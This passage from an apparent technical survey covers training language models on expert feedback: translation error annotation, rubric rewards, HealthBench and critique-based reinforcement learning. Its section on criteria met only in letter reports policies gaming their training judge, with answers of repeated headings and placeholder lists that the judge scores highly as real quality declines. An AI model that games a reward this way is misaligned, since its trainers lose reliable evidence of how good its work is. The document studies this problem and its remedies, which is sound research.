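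Freitag and colleagues had other professionals rate the same translations from 0 to 6. These ratings and the MQM scores gave mostly the same ranking of translation systems, but their rank correlation on individual segments was only about 0.5. The weaker agreement on segments matters for training because reinforcement learning depends on the scores of individual outputs.

The team suggests that one reason for the difference is that an annotator who has to point to an error is less likely to penalise a translation merely for being unusual. The study included a human translation that linguists had paraphrased as freely as they could. It ranked above every machine translation on both forms, but the gap was wider under MQM.

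Much of the detail in MQM has little effect on the final score. Counting only the major errors ranked the systems in almost the same order as counting everything. A trainer who needs only a score could use a simpler form. The error categories are more useful for deciding what to fix. Mistranslation, for example, accounted for most of the major errors in both language pairs.

MQM guidelines estimate that annotation costs about $1 per segment with three annotators, though the cost varies greatly, and recommend 30-minute sessions. Giving annotators a model's markings to correct can make better use of their time. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), annotators could change, delete or add to the errors that a strong language model had marked. This produced better annotations than starting from scratch, and the human annotation cost no more.

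### Training on marked errors

A single score for a whole segment doesn't show where the errors are. Five minor errors lower the score by 5 points, as does the single word "cancelled" in the translation above. Training can use the location of each error to give every word its own reward, which discourages "cancelled" without discouraging "the doctor".

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues had annotators mark irrelevant passages, factual errors and missing information in long answers to questions. The team then trained a separate reward model for each type of problem. The combined rewards produced better answers than a single reward model trained on preferences between whole answers.

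For translation, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, used an automatic system called xCOMET in place of human annotators. It marks errors in a translation and assigns each a severity, and every word in a marked stretch gets the same reward. The researchers then tested several scales for turning severity into reward:

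| Scale | Correct word | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET-22 score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no reward | – | – | – | – | 86.01 |
| Right or wrong | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| MQM weights | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| The team's own scale | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| The same numbers as penalties | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

The scores come from English-to-French translation, and COMET-22 is an automatic metric. MQM weights work well for ranking translation systems but gave no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning on translated sentences, so weights that suit evaluation may not suit training. Ramos and colleagues attribute the success of their scale to its gradual steps, because abrupt changes in reward can make training unstable. That can't be the whole explanation, since the scale in the last row has the same steps in reverse order and didn't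 help. Another difference between the two scales is that the successful one has its largest gap between correct words and minor errors, while the last one has its largest gap between major and critical errors.

Word-level rewards showed a smaller benefit in human ratings than in automatic metrics. Two professional translators scored 200 English-to-German translations from 0 to 100. Translations from the model trained with word-level rewards averaged 61.5, compared with 62.2 for one reward per sentence and 59.4 for ordinary fine-tuning. On a second test set with longer passages, a stronger model scored 82.6 with word-level rewards and 80.3 with sentence-level rewards. The advantage was greatest for long passages, where it is hardest to tell which words caused a single score.

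Marked errors can also be used to train the judge. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model that assesses translations. The model is rewarded for giving a score close to the human one, for naming the right types of error (with partial credit for naming some of them), and for describing the errors in words close to a reference description. The paper includes a prompt for a language model to expand brief human remarks into error types and fuller descriptions, so experts may only need to write a few words.

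### Turning comments into reusable metrics

MQM works because translators already agree on what kinds of error exist. Most open-ended tasks have no agreed list of error types. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026) derives such a list from free-form comments. It applies the method to agents, language models that carry out a task over many steps, such as finding a product on a shopping site.

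A person reads the record of a complete run and writes a comment, which takes less than five minutes. The instructions ask for specific good or bad behaviour and discourage remarks like "the agent is good at solving the task". A language model then processes the comments:

1. It splits each comment into separate points and links each point to the behaviour it refers to. Every point has three parts: the behaviour, the opinion about it, and whether the opinion is positive or negative.
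2. It groups similar behaviours from all the comments into metrics. Each metric has a definition and lists of good and bad examples.
3. A judge model scores every run on every metric as good, bad or not applicable.
4. Another model checks whether those scores match the points in the original comments.

For instance, the editor's remark about the lamp would become a negative point about the third sentence. Together with similar remarks about other stories, it could form a metric for continuity. The result resembles a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rubrics from free comments by their explicit criteria, which a grader can check one by one.

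The last step measures coverage, the share of the human points that match one of the judge's scores, and redundancy, the share of the judge's good or bad scores that match no human point. In one example, a user asked for a recipe with chicken and quinoa. The comment made two points, that the agent found a recipe efficiently and that the recipe lacked the ingredients. The judge gave four good or bad scores, and only one matched a point in the comment, so coverage was 1/2 and redundancy was 3/4.

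To choose the metrics, Zhu and colleagues generate 20 sets of between 4 and 13 metrics. They keep the sets whose coverage is within one percentage point of the best, pick the least redundant of these, and repeat the search with sizes close to that set's. Coverage stopped improving at 6 to 10 metrics. The best sets covered 88% of the points for two collections of web tasks but only 60% for a collection of varied social conversations. Coverage on comments the method had not used was less than five percentage points lower. Removing the examples cut coverage by up to 30% on one dataset.

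A metric with high redundancy may still be useful, because a person writing one short comment will leave out many true things, and the judge may be right about behaviour the person didn't mention. What people notice also limits coverage. Earlier researchers had traced 25% of failures on one set of web tasks to the agent misreading the screen. The metrics missed this problem entirely, and Zhu and colleagues' annotators had read the runs as text, without screenshots.

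The team also used the metrics to improve an agent playing a puzzle game in which the player can change the rules. In each of three stages, people commented on 18 runs, three for each of six puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model playing the game, then revised its own instructions to score better on the resulting metrics. Its success rate across all 40 puzzles rose by about 20%, although it had not optimised for winning. The rate dipped in the third stage, when the model began to overthink. Commenting took under five minutes per run, or less than four and a half hours for all 54 runs. Some of the gain may have come from repeated revision, regardless of the quality of the metrics. The comments also came from the paper's own authors, who knew what kind of comment the method needed.

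### How specific the direction should be

A form can ask an expert for one sentence or for a page. *Aligning Autoresearch*, published by Meta in October 2026, compares the two in an experiment called AutoBenchmark. The research agent Muse Spark 1.1 had to build a benchmark of ten tasks difficult for AI research agents. Over ten rounds, Muse Spark and a weaker model attempted the tasks, and the agent revised them. Since a broken task is also hard to solve, judge models checked each version for problems such as impossible requirements.

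The agent built each benchmark with no human direction, with one sentence about what the benchmark should measure, or with a detailed specification. The researchers then gave the best version of each benchmark to Claude Opus 5, which had not helped build it. A lower score means a harder benchmark, which was the aim.

| Human direction | Benchmark | Claude Opus 5 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chosen by the agent | 98.0 |
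| One sentence | Judging whether a reply to a reviewer resolves the criticism | 83.1 |
| Detailed | Same | 65.9 |
| One sentence | Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 90.7 |
| Detailed | Same | 84.4 |

Detailed direction gave harder benchmarks on both topics, but we can't tell from the table how much of the difference came from the wording. The detailed specification came with sources chosen by a person, which the one-sentence direction lacked. The drop from 98.0 also reflects a change of topic, because the agent chose its own benchmark in the single run without direction. With only ten tasks per benchmark, one task can move the score by up to ten points.

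A third benchmark, about finding silent bugs that make a model train badly, allowed a cleaner comparison. After five rounds, Muse Spark still scored above 92, so the benchmark was too easy. The researchers split the run in two and gave one branch three further instructions: make the solver work on a job lasting several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and test how the repaired program behaves. Both branches had the same agent, topic and sources. Nemotron, a model that had not been used to guide the revisions, eventually scored 48.8 on the benchmark from the branch with the extra instructions and 83.8 on the other.

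Those three instructions are the most useful kind of critique because each tells the agent what to change. They guided the agent only during that run and did not change its weights, so it would need the same advice again on its next benchmark. The scores show that human direction made the tasks harder, but the only check that the tasks were sound came from judge models that ran on Muse Spark, the same model the agent used.

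## Rubrics written from expert judgement and applied by a model

An expert who makes the same complaint about fifty stories could write it down once as a criterion and let a judge model check every later story against it. A rubric is a set of such criteria, and a rubric reward is the score an output gets when the judge applies them. The experts do their work before training starts, and the judge can then grade 100,000 outputs without them. The reward is inaccurate if the rubric leaves out something the experts value, or if the judge misapplies the criteria.

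### Scoring two answers by hand

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as the weighted share of the criteria that an output meets. For each criterion j, the judge returns c_j = 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not. With weights w_j, the reward is

r = (w_1 c_1 + … + w_k c_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however many criteria a question has. If the only criterion is a correct final answer, and a program can check it, the formula reduces to RLVR.

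One of the team's medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man in the first four hours to treat dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives a total shortfall of 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is harmful. Suppose answer A works through the formula, quotes the patient's blood values, notes that the condition is severe and needs care, and then recommends all 780 mEq. Answer B says only, "Give about 150 mEq over the first four hours."

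| Criterion | Label | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the total amount | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
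| Notes that the condition is severe and calls for caution | Optional | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Does not give the full amount without mentioning the risk | Pitfall | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total (out of 5.3) | | | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Reward | | | 0.51 | 0.36 |

Answer A recommends five times the reference dose but gets the higher reward. Each criterion is reasonable on its own, but summing the scores lets good working make up for a harmful conclusion.

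### One overall grade instead of a sum

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one grade from 1 to 10. The judge can then mark answer A down heavily for its dose, whatever else the answer gets right, but nobody can trace a low grade to a particular criterion.

The team trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO on about 20,000 medical questions and, in a separate run, on about 20,000 science questions. Other language models wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The baseline used the same judge without a rubric. Implicit aggregation scored up to 31% higher than this baseline (in relative terms) on HealthBench, a medical test, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. It also did better overall than explicit aggregation,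 whose fixed weights the team describes as brittle. Removing the importance labels did not lower the HealthBench score, which was 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them. Using a single generic rubric for every question, with criteria such as "concise" and "correct", worked less well than using rubrics specific to each question.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward and also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the 31% gain may reflect traits that GPT-4o-mini scores highly but that don't make answers better. The gain on GPQA-Diamond does not have this problem because the questions have known answers, but it is much smaller.

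### HealthBench and what physicians' criteria added

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health, for which clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. A judge model checks each answer against the criteria for its conversation. The results are also broken down by axes such as accuracy, completeness, communication and awareness of context. Licensed clinicians have vetted an ideal answer for 4,203 of the conversations.

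Physicians had already written rubrics for these conversations, so Gunjal and colleagues could compare the physicians' rubrics with ones written by models. They held out 1,000 conversations for testing and trained on about 3,500 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating the expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's grade, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's grade by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
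| Rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the reference answer to the model that wrote the rubrics added 3.9 points. Its rubrics then worked about as well as the physicians' own, which suggests that an expert who has written a good answer need not also write the criteria. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics instead, without any reference answers, the trained policy scored 34.2%, almost the same as with the physicians' rubrics. This result weakens the team's conclusion that expert guidance is crucial. A better rubric writer made up for most of the missing guidance, perhaps because a model's training data already contains so much medical knowledge.

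These scores mean little if the judge cannot apply the criteria. To test whether it can, the team took 3,027 ideal answers and had a model make each one worse, for instance by removing a safety warning or adding outdated advice. People checked that the altered versions were worse. Judges of every size picked the ideal answer more often when they had the rubric, and small judges improved most. However, deliberate flaws are probably easier to spot than the differences between two unaltered answers from the same policy.

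### From 100 graded queries to a reward

HealthBench took a very large amount of physicians' time. The Vanguard study by Bansal and colleagues asks for much less. The team builds the reward for its query rewriter in four steps:

1. Experts grade about 100 pairs of a question and a rewrite. The sample mixes real rewrites with verbatim copies, and successful searches with failures. Each pair gets 0, 1 or 2 for whether the retrieved passages answer the question. The experts also explain the grade along four axes: whether the rewrite keeps the user's intent, names the key entities, is specific, and is well formed.
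2. The team turns the explanations into a prompt for a judge model, with a description of what earns 0, 1 or 2 on each axis.
3. The team checks that the judge's scores follow the experts' grades and that good rewrites score above poor ones.
4. GRPO trains the policy while the judge stays fixed.

The weights are 0.35 for intent, 0.25 each for entities and specificity, and 0.15 for form. For the question "when did the bridge in san francisco open", the rewrite "San Francisco bridge history" might get 1, 1, 0 and 2 out of 2, which gives 0.35 × ½ + 0.25 × ½ + 0 + 0.15 = 0.45. "Golden Gate Bridge opening date" might get full marks, for a score of 1. The second query would still score higher even if both searches missed the answer. Chen and colleagues call a rubric with graded dimensions "analytic" and one with yes-or-no criteria, like the bicarbonate rubric, "atomic".

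The final reward mixes this score with one that a program computes from the retrieved passages. The rubric's share was 15%, 30% or 45%.

Bansal and colleagues prefer graded scores because a pass-or-fail reward often leaves a group without a learning signal. If each of G outputs passes with probability p, the chance of this is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

This gives the 43% mentioned earlier for p = 0.1 and G = 8. The formula is symmetric, so a question the policy gets right nine times in ten is just as likely to produce a useless group. At p = 0.5 the chance is below 1%.

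About 44% of the groups had some variation under the full reward, compared with 6.5% under the pass-or-fail reward. The experts' criteria account for only about three points of that increase, because the program's graded score already produced variation in 41.4% of groups before the team added the rubric. In 18% of the groups, every rewrite failed. If that figure and the 6.5% describe the same groups, every rewrite succeeded in about three-quarters of them. Most of the groups without variation therefore came from easy questions, which left no near misses for experts to reward.

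The rubric improved the quality of the search results more. It raised the share of questions with an answer in the first three passages by about two points. For the first ten passages, the share was 83.3% with no rewriting, 82.0% with the program's score alone and 83.9% with the rubric. The rubric also helped when the number of passages changed between training and testing. Policies trained on the top ten passages and tested on the top three found an answer for about 73.6% of questions with the rubric and 69.0% without it. This is probably because the rubric grades the query itself, so its score does not depend on how many passages the search returns.

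The study also claims gains of up to 6%, but this figure compares the best policy with one trained on a pass-or-fail reward, which did worse than leaving the question unchanged (68.0% against 71.9%). The pass-or-fail policy was also at a disadvantage because the team replaced groups that had no variation when training on the graded rewards, but not when training on the pass-or-fail reward.

A more serious weakness is that the study used public questions with known answers, so the task had an automated metric throughout. The program searched for those answers when it computed its part of the reward, and the annotators could see them while grading. A firm's own archive would have no known answers, so the program could not compute its part, which made up 55% to 85% of the total reward. The judge's prompt also contained no financial terminology or regulation, so the study has not yet tested the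 specialist knowledge that motivated it.

The validation is also weak, because the examples in the judge's prompt came from the same 100 graded pairs used to validate it, and the paper doesn't report how well the judge agreed with the grades. The results show that a rubric drawn from 100 examples can improve on a metric, but they don't show that it can replace one.

### Learning a rubric from expert texts

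RL-XAR (Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics) learns its criteria from texts that experts have already written, so it needs no new work from them. The Meta paper *Aligning Autoresearch* introduces the method after showing that ordinary judge models undervalue expert writing.

The researchers took good computer-science papers, removed one section from each, and had Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 write a replacement of similar length. The same two models acted as judges. When a judge compared the two versions directly, it preferred the model's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 first produced instructions for writing a rubric for each section, the model's version won every time. Preferring the model's version is a failure only if the published section is better, which the researchers assume because they selected the papers for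 quality.

Rubrics of this kind tended to be checklists of the claims, methods and results that a section should mention. A model that restated material from the whole paper met most of the criteria, while the human author lost points for details left out on purpose. RL-XAR corrects the checklists in a loop:

1. The current policy writes a continuation for each expert text, from the same starting point as the expert.
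2. A model writes a rubric for each text by following a general instruction, and a judge scores both continuations.
3. Another model sees where the policy outscored the expert and revises the general instruction to widen the expert's lead. The instruction has a length limit, so it can't simply accumulate criteria.
4. GRPO trains the policy on the new rubrics, and the loop starts again with the improved policy.

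In a trial with eight papers for learning and five held out, the average score gap on the held-out papers went from 4.2 points in the model's favour to 2.8 points in the human's. The new rubrics rewarded selection and economy. An optimiser that only has to separate experts from models could end up rewarding an irrelevant sign of human authorship, such as a favourite punctuation mark. To check for this, the researchers sorted human papers by writing quality. The humans' lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for the best papers, 0.95 for the middle group and 0.37 for the weakest. An irrelevant sign of authorship is unlikely to vary with quality in this way, so the learned criteria probably capture some real differences in quality.

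The team then trained Qwen3.5-27B on three kinds of writing. GPT-5.6 assigned the scores below using the learned rubrics, on a scale where the human text gets 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of academic papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Continuing a story | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

Only the trained policy had been trained on these rubrics, so the table is not evidence that it writes better stories than the other models. The academic task shows how much training on the rubrics can distort the score. After one round of training, the policy scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, higher than the human authors. Its score on the next round's rubrics fell from 10.4 to 7.0, but recovered after a second round of training.

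The human evidence consists of 38 blind comparisons, in which readers preferred the trained policy's text to the untrained model's by 16 to 2 for academic sections and 19 to 1 for stories. These margins are too large to attribute to chance, but the readers were the paper's own authors. They were experts on the academic sections, which came from their own papers, but the paper does not present them as experts in fiction. Nobody compared the policy's writing with the original expert text, or with the output of a policy trained on ordinary rubrics. The comparisons therefore show that training improved the model, but not that the learned rubrics caused the improvement.

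Together, the medical study and the Meta study suggest when a model can write the rubric, although neither compares all three sources of criteria (experts, models and expert texts). In medicine, model-written rubrics worked about as well as the physicians', perhaps because much of writing a good answer is including the right facts. In academic writing, where part of the skill is leaving things out, the wrong text scored higher on a model's checklist.

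### Missing criteria

Training does not reward a quality that no criterion mentions, and that quality may get worse. In the story experiment, sentences averaged 13 words before RL-XAR training and 27 afterwards, compared with 17 in the human text. The rubric score still rose from 2.8 to 8.2. The Meta team then added a reward, computed by a program, for matching the human text in measurable features such as sentence length and punctuation. The average fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. This fix is simple, but it works only for features that a program can measure and that someone has thought to include.

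### Criteria met only in letter

A policy can also meet a criterion without doing what the criterion's author wanted. If a rubric rewards stories with a surprising ending, the policy may learn to add the same twist to every story. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this problem on medical and scientific questions in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3 models of several sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. For medicine, this set was the hard part of HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians.

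With the largest model, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score on the medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. A fixed difference in strictness would not explain this divergence, because the two scores would still move together. Late in training, the policy's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. On average, about 40% of all medical criteria were accepted by the training judge but rejected by the stronger one. No physician graded the answers, so the evidence for the decline comes from the stronger judge, which is also a model.

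The team's remedy, rubric dropout, omits a random part of each rubric from the reward at every step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A trick that satisfies one criterion brings no reward when that criterion is omitted. The late averages below cover steps 400 to 600, and all scores come from the stronger judge.

| Share of criteria left out | Medical: peak | Medical: late average | Science: peak | Science: late average |
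|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, and it barely changed the peaks. A trainer who stopped the ordinary science run at its peak would have a policy ten points better than the late average with dropout. But the trainer needs regular grading by an expert or a stronger judge to find the peak, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge. Dropout is therefore most useful to a trainer who can't tell when to stop.

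Duplicate criteria weaken the protection. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. Leaving out similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and it further improved the stronger judge's scores. Giving more weight instead to the criteria that best separate the answers in a group did worse than no intervention (27.0% against 28.2% on the medical questions). Yang and colleagues suspect that these are often the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

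Dropout leaves any faulty criteria in the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before reinforcement learning begins, and presents this as an addition to remedies used during training. Another option, which the Meta team tried on stories, is to train an adversary alongside the policy. One model learned to write rubrics that separated the expert's text from the policy's, while the policy learned to satisfy them. The policy's score on the earlier fixed rubric rose from 2.8 to 6.0. Training directly on the fixed rubric raised the score to 8.2, but the adversarially trained policy had not been trained on that rubric, so its gain is harder to explain as exploiting the rubric.

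### Saturated scores and mistaken judges

A criterion stops being useful once every output in a group gets nearly the same score on it. By the end of the medical run without dropout, the training reward averaged 98% of its maximum, which left little to learn from. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) widen the differences by stretching the scores on each criterion within a group. Scores of 0.97, 0.94 and 0.91, all above the passing threshold, become 1, 0.75 and 0.5. If the whole group falls below the threshold, the scores stretch only from 0 to 0.5, so the best failing answer never gets full credit. Stretching makes sense for exact scores from a program, but it would magnify the noise in scores from a noisy judge.

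The same team reduces the judge's mistakes by having a program check criteria that concern a definite value. A model extracts the value from the answer without seeing the correct one, and the program compares the two. For the bicarbonate question, the model would report "780 mEq" and the program would mark the dose wrong. On answers the researchers wrote to fool the system, it wrongly gave credit in 18.0% of cases, compared with 21.2% when a model did the checking and 22.4% when the extracting model could see the correct values. Across 15 tests of questions about images, the full method averaged 77.7% to 78.2%, depending on the training data, against 76.4% to 77.4% for ordinary RLVR. All the training questions had known answers and models wrote the rubrics, so the results provide little evidence about how the method would work for stories, where few criteria concern a value that a program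 could compare.

Yu and colleagues also give a reward of 0 to any answer that fails an essential criterion, so that minor strengths can't make up for a major fault. Answer A, with its 780 mEq, would then get 0, but so would answer B, because the rubric also lists the formula as essential. Comparing the two would give the policy no training signal. Someone who knows the field has to decide which criteria an answer can fail and still be acceptable.

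## Training a model from written critiques

A rubric keeps only what an expert's critiques have in common. A system can also learn from the individual critiques, each written about one particular output. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* arranges methods for doing this by how much of the critique they keep, from the full text down to a single number. The methods also differ in how they use the critique. Some use it to guide a rewrite, then train the policy to produce that rewrite without the critique. Others train the policy on the critique directly, use it to train the judge model that supplies the reward, or store it in a memory that the system consults without any change to its weights.

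The editor's comment on the lighthouse paragraph can be used in all four ways. The editor asked for Mara to either notice the strangely lit lamp or carry a torch, and for the dripping coat to stay.

### Learning from the rewrite

The trainer shows the policy its own paragraph with the editor's comment and asks for a new version. Suppose the new version reads, "By the beam of her torch she saw a wet coat hanging on the door, still dripping." The trainer then removes the first draft and the comment, and trains the policy to produce the new version from the original prompt. The aim is for the policy to get the light right on its first attempt, without an editor's comment.

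Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues developed this approach in 2022 and 2023, using human-written feedback on summaries of Reddit posts. Song and colleagues describe the training step as a form of rejection sampling that makes a rewrite more probable if it is better than the original and discards it otherwise. The policy therefore learns nothing from the discarded rewrites.

Reinforcement learning can also use failed answers. In Critique-GRPO, Zhang and colleagues' method, the policy first answers a question several times, as in ordinary GRPO. If every answer is wrong, ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal, so a critic comments on each answer and the policy revises it. The method then adds some of the revisions to the group of original answers, choosing correct ones first. Suppose the group has eight wrong original answers and two revisions, one of them correct. The average reward is 0.1,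 so the correct revision gets an advantage of 0.9 and each wrong answer gets −0.1. (The method does not divide by the standard deviation.) Training also gives extra weight to words in a revision that the policy would rarely have chosen on its own.

The team trained on 4,000 mathematics questions and averaged the results of eight tests in mathematics, science and general knowledge. All the tasks had checkable answers. Models wrote the step-by-step critiques, and a program filled in the simpler ones.

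| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| GRPO without its normalising terms | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Critique-GRPO, told only "incorrect" | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO, also told the right answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique | 47.1% | 68.3% |

Detailed critiques raised the score about four points above the better version of GRPO. A little under half of that gain remained when the policy was told only that its answer was wrong, so part of the benefit comes from having another try. Qwen3-8B also reached 68.1% when it wrote its own critiques, so the method didn't need a more knowledgeable critic. An expert should have more to add when the policy can't see what is wrong with its output, but mathematics questions don't test this when the policy can criticise its own answers.

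How training uses the revisions matters as much as the critiques do. Simply adding a revision to the group raised the smaller model's average by 0.6 points. Selecting better revisions added another 0.7, and giving extra weight to unfamiliar words added 3.1. Fine-tuning on revisions of the remaining failures only after GRPO had finished gave 43.2%, about four points less than revising throughout.

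Song and colleagues use a similar method, which they call self-distillation, but they compare each revision's reward with the average reward of the first drafts. Suppose two of eight first drafts succeed and critiques let the policy fix the other six. If the algorithm compares the six revisions with one another, their advantages are all zero, even though the critiques worked. Compared with the first drafts' average of 0.25, each revision has an advantage of 0.75.

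The policy wrote the revision after seeing the comment, and might almost never write the same text without it. The textbook correction multiplies each update by the ratio between the revision's probabilities with and without the comment. On competition mathematics, the average logarithm of this ratio was 142, which corresponds to a factor of about 10⁶², far too large to train with. Song and colleagues leave out the correction. This introduces some bias, but it worked better than limiting the ratio to a narrow range.

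### Training the policy on the critique itself

The policy can also learn to predict what the critic will write. The trainer gives the policy the paragraph it wrote and trains it to produce the editor's comment about the lamp. Because the same weights produce both the stories and the predicted comments, this training can change how the policy represents a story, even though it doesn't directly train the policy to write differently.

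Song and colleagues add this step, which they call feedback modelling, to ordinary reinforcement learning. It helps most when success is rare. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a model trained only on rewards needs about 1,000 attempts to estimate even one part of the update, whereas every failed attempt can still receive a full critique. Their mathematical analysis, in a simplified setting, shows that predicting critiques changes parts of the model that rare rewards barely affect, but it doesn't prove that the outputs improve.

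The team ran experiments on puzzles, mathematics and creative writing. The policy was Llama-3.1-8B, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote all the critiques in place of an expert. At test time, the policy had one attempt and no feedback. The table also includes Feedback Descent, a method that improves the prompt without changing the model's weights.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | Feedback Descent | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
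|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzle (who is lying?) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 5.5% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path on a grid | 3.4% | 38.5% | 3.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 41.5% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.25 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing, out of 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 5.30 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The puzzles and mathematics questions have checkable answers. Judge models graded the writing.

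The gains on the puzzles look very large, but some critiques contained the solution. In one grid puzzle printed in the paper, the critique lists every square on the way to the goal, which makes it a demonstration and reveals far more than a remark about an error. On MATH500, where GRPO alone already did well, the two methods added only two to four points.

The story-writing task is closer to the problem of training without a metric. Both methods raised the LitBench score well above GRPO's, but Feedback Descent came close to them with 20 training examples and no change to the weights. On WritingBench, which includes legal, business and academic writing, Feedback Descent did worse than the untrained model, while the trained policies improved. All the training was on stories, so changes to the weights seem to have carried over to other kinds of writing better than changes to the prompt. However,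 no person read the results, and the scores may partly reflect preferences that the critic and the judges share.

The team tested whether the wording of the critiques mattered by replacing each critique with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on the logic puzzle and mathematics. The same test on stories would have been more informative, because a story can't simply be "incorrect".

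### Asking for the output that would earn praise

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the comment before the output. The policy trains on prompts, outputs and comments, and learns to write each output given its prompt and the comment it received. Given the editor's comment about the lamp, it learns to write the faulty paragraph. This teaches the policy which kinds of writing lead to which comments. At test time, the user supplies the comment they would like to make, such as "consistent and frightening", and the policy writes to match.

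In theory, the trained policy gives an output o the probability

P(o | x, c) ∝ P₀(o | x) × P(c | x, o)

where x is the prompt, c the comment and P₀ the original policy. Suppose the original policy writes a contradictory paragraph 80% of the time and a consistent one 20% of the time. The editor would write "consistent and frightening" about 5% of the contradictory paragraphs, having missed the mistake, and about half of the consistent ones. The two products are 0.04 and 0.10. After training, a request for that comment produces a consistent paragraph 0.10 / 0.14 = 71% of the time.

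The method needs no reward and no decision about whether a comment is favourable overall, which suits experts' comments because they usually mix praise and blame. If experts called some paragraphs "frightening but inconsistent" and others "consistent but dull", the policy may be able to write one that is both frightening and consistent, even if no training example was both. Luo and colleagues compare this with an image generator that can draw a banana surfing on the ocean. In a later stage, the policy writes outputs to match favourable comments, receives new comments on those outputs, and trains on the new comments.

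The evidence is still preliminary. Luo and colleagues report that what they call a naive implementation of their method matched or beat GRPO in pilot experiments.

### Turning a comment into rewards for words

A comment can also show which words are at fault. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Microsoft and two universities, automatically turns free-form comments into the word-level rewards described in the section on feedback forms. For the lighthouse paragraph, each word of "By its bright light" would get a reward of −1, each word about the dripping coat +1, and every other word 0. The team had GPT-4o write critiques of sample outputs and quote the good and poor passages. They then trained a smaller reward model to do both, and used the resulting word-level rewards to train the policy with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO.

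| Task | PPO, one reward per output | Marks without a critique | Marks with a critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (ROUGE-L) | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Programming (tests passed) | 62.5% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
| General questions (AlpacaEval) | 32.4% | 28.6% | 34.7% |

Programs can check the code, ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a human summary, and AlpacaEval relies on a judge model. On two of the three tasks, training did worse when GPT-4o marked words without first explaining its judgement than when the whole output got one reward. This is probably because GPT-4o chose better passages after writing down what was wrong, so the written critique helps even when training uses only the marks.

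Critiques written by people were also tested on the summaries. Mapped to passages in the same way, they gave a ROUGE-L score of 0.286, almost the same as GPT-4o's 0.291 and clearly above PPO's. This is direct evidence that human critiques can be used to train a policy this way, although overlap with a reference is a weak measure of a summary's quality.

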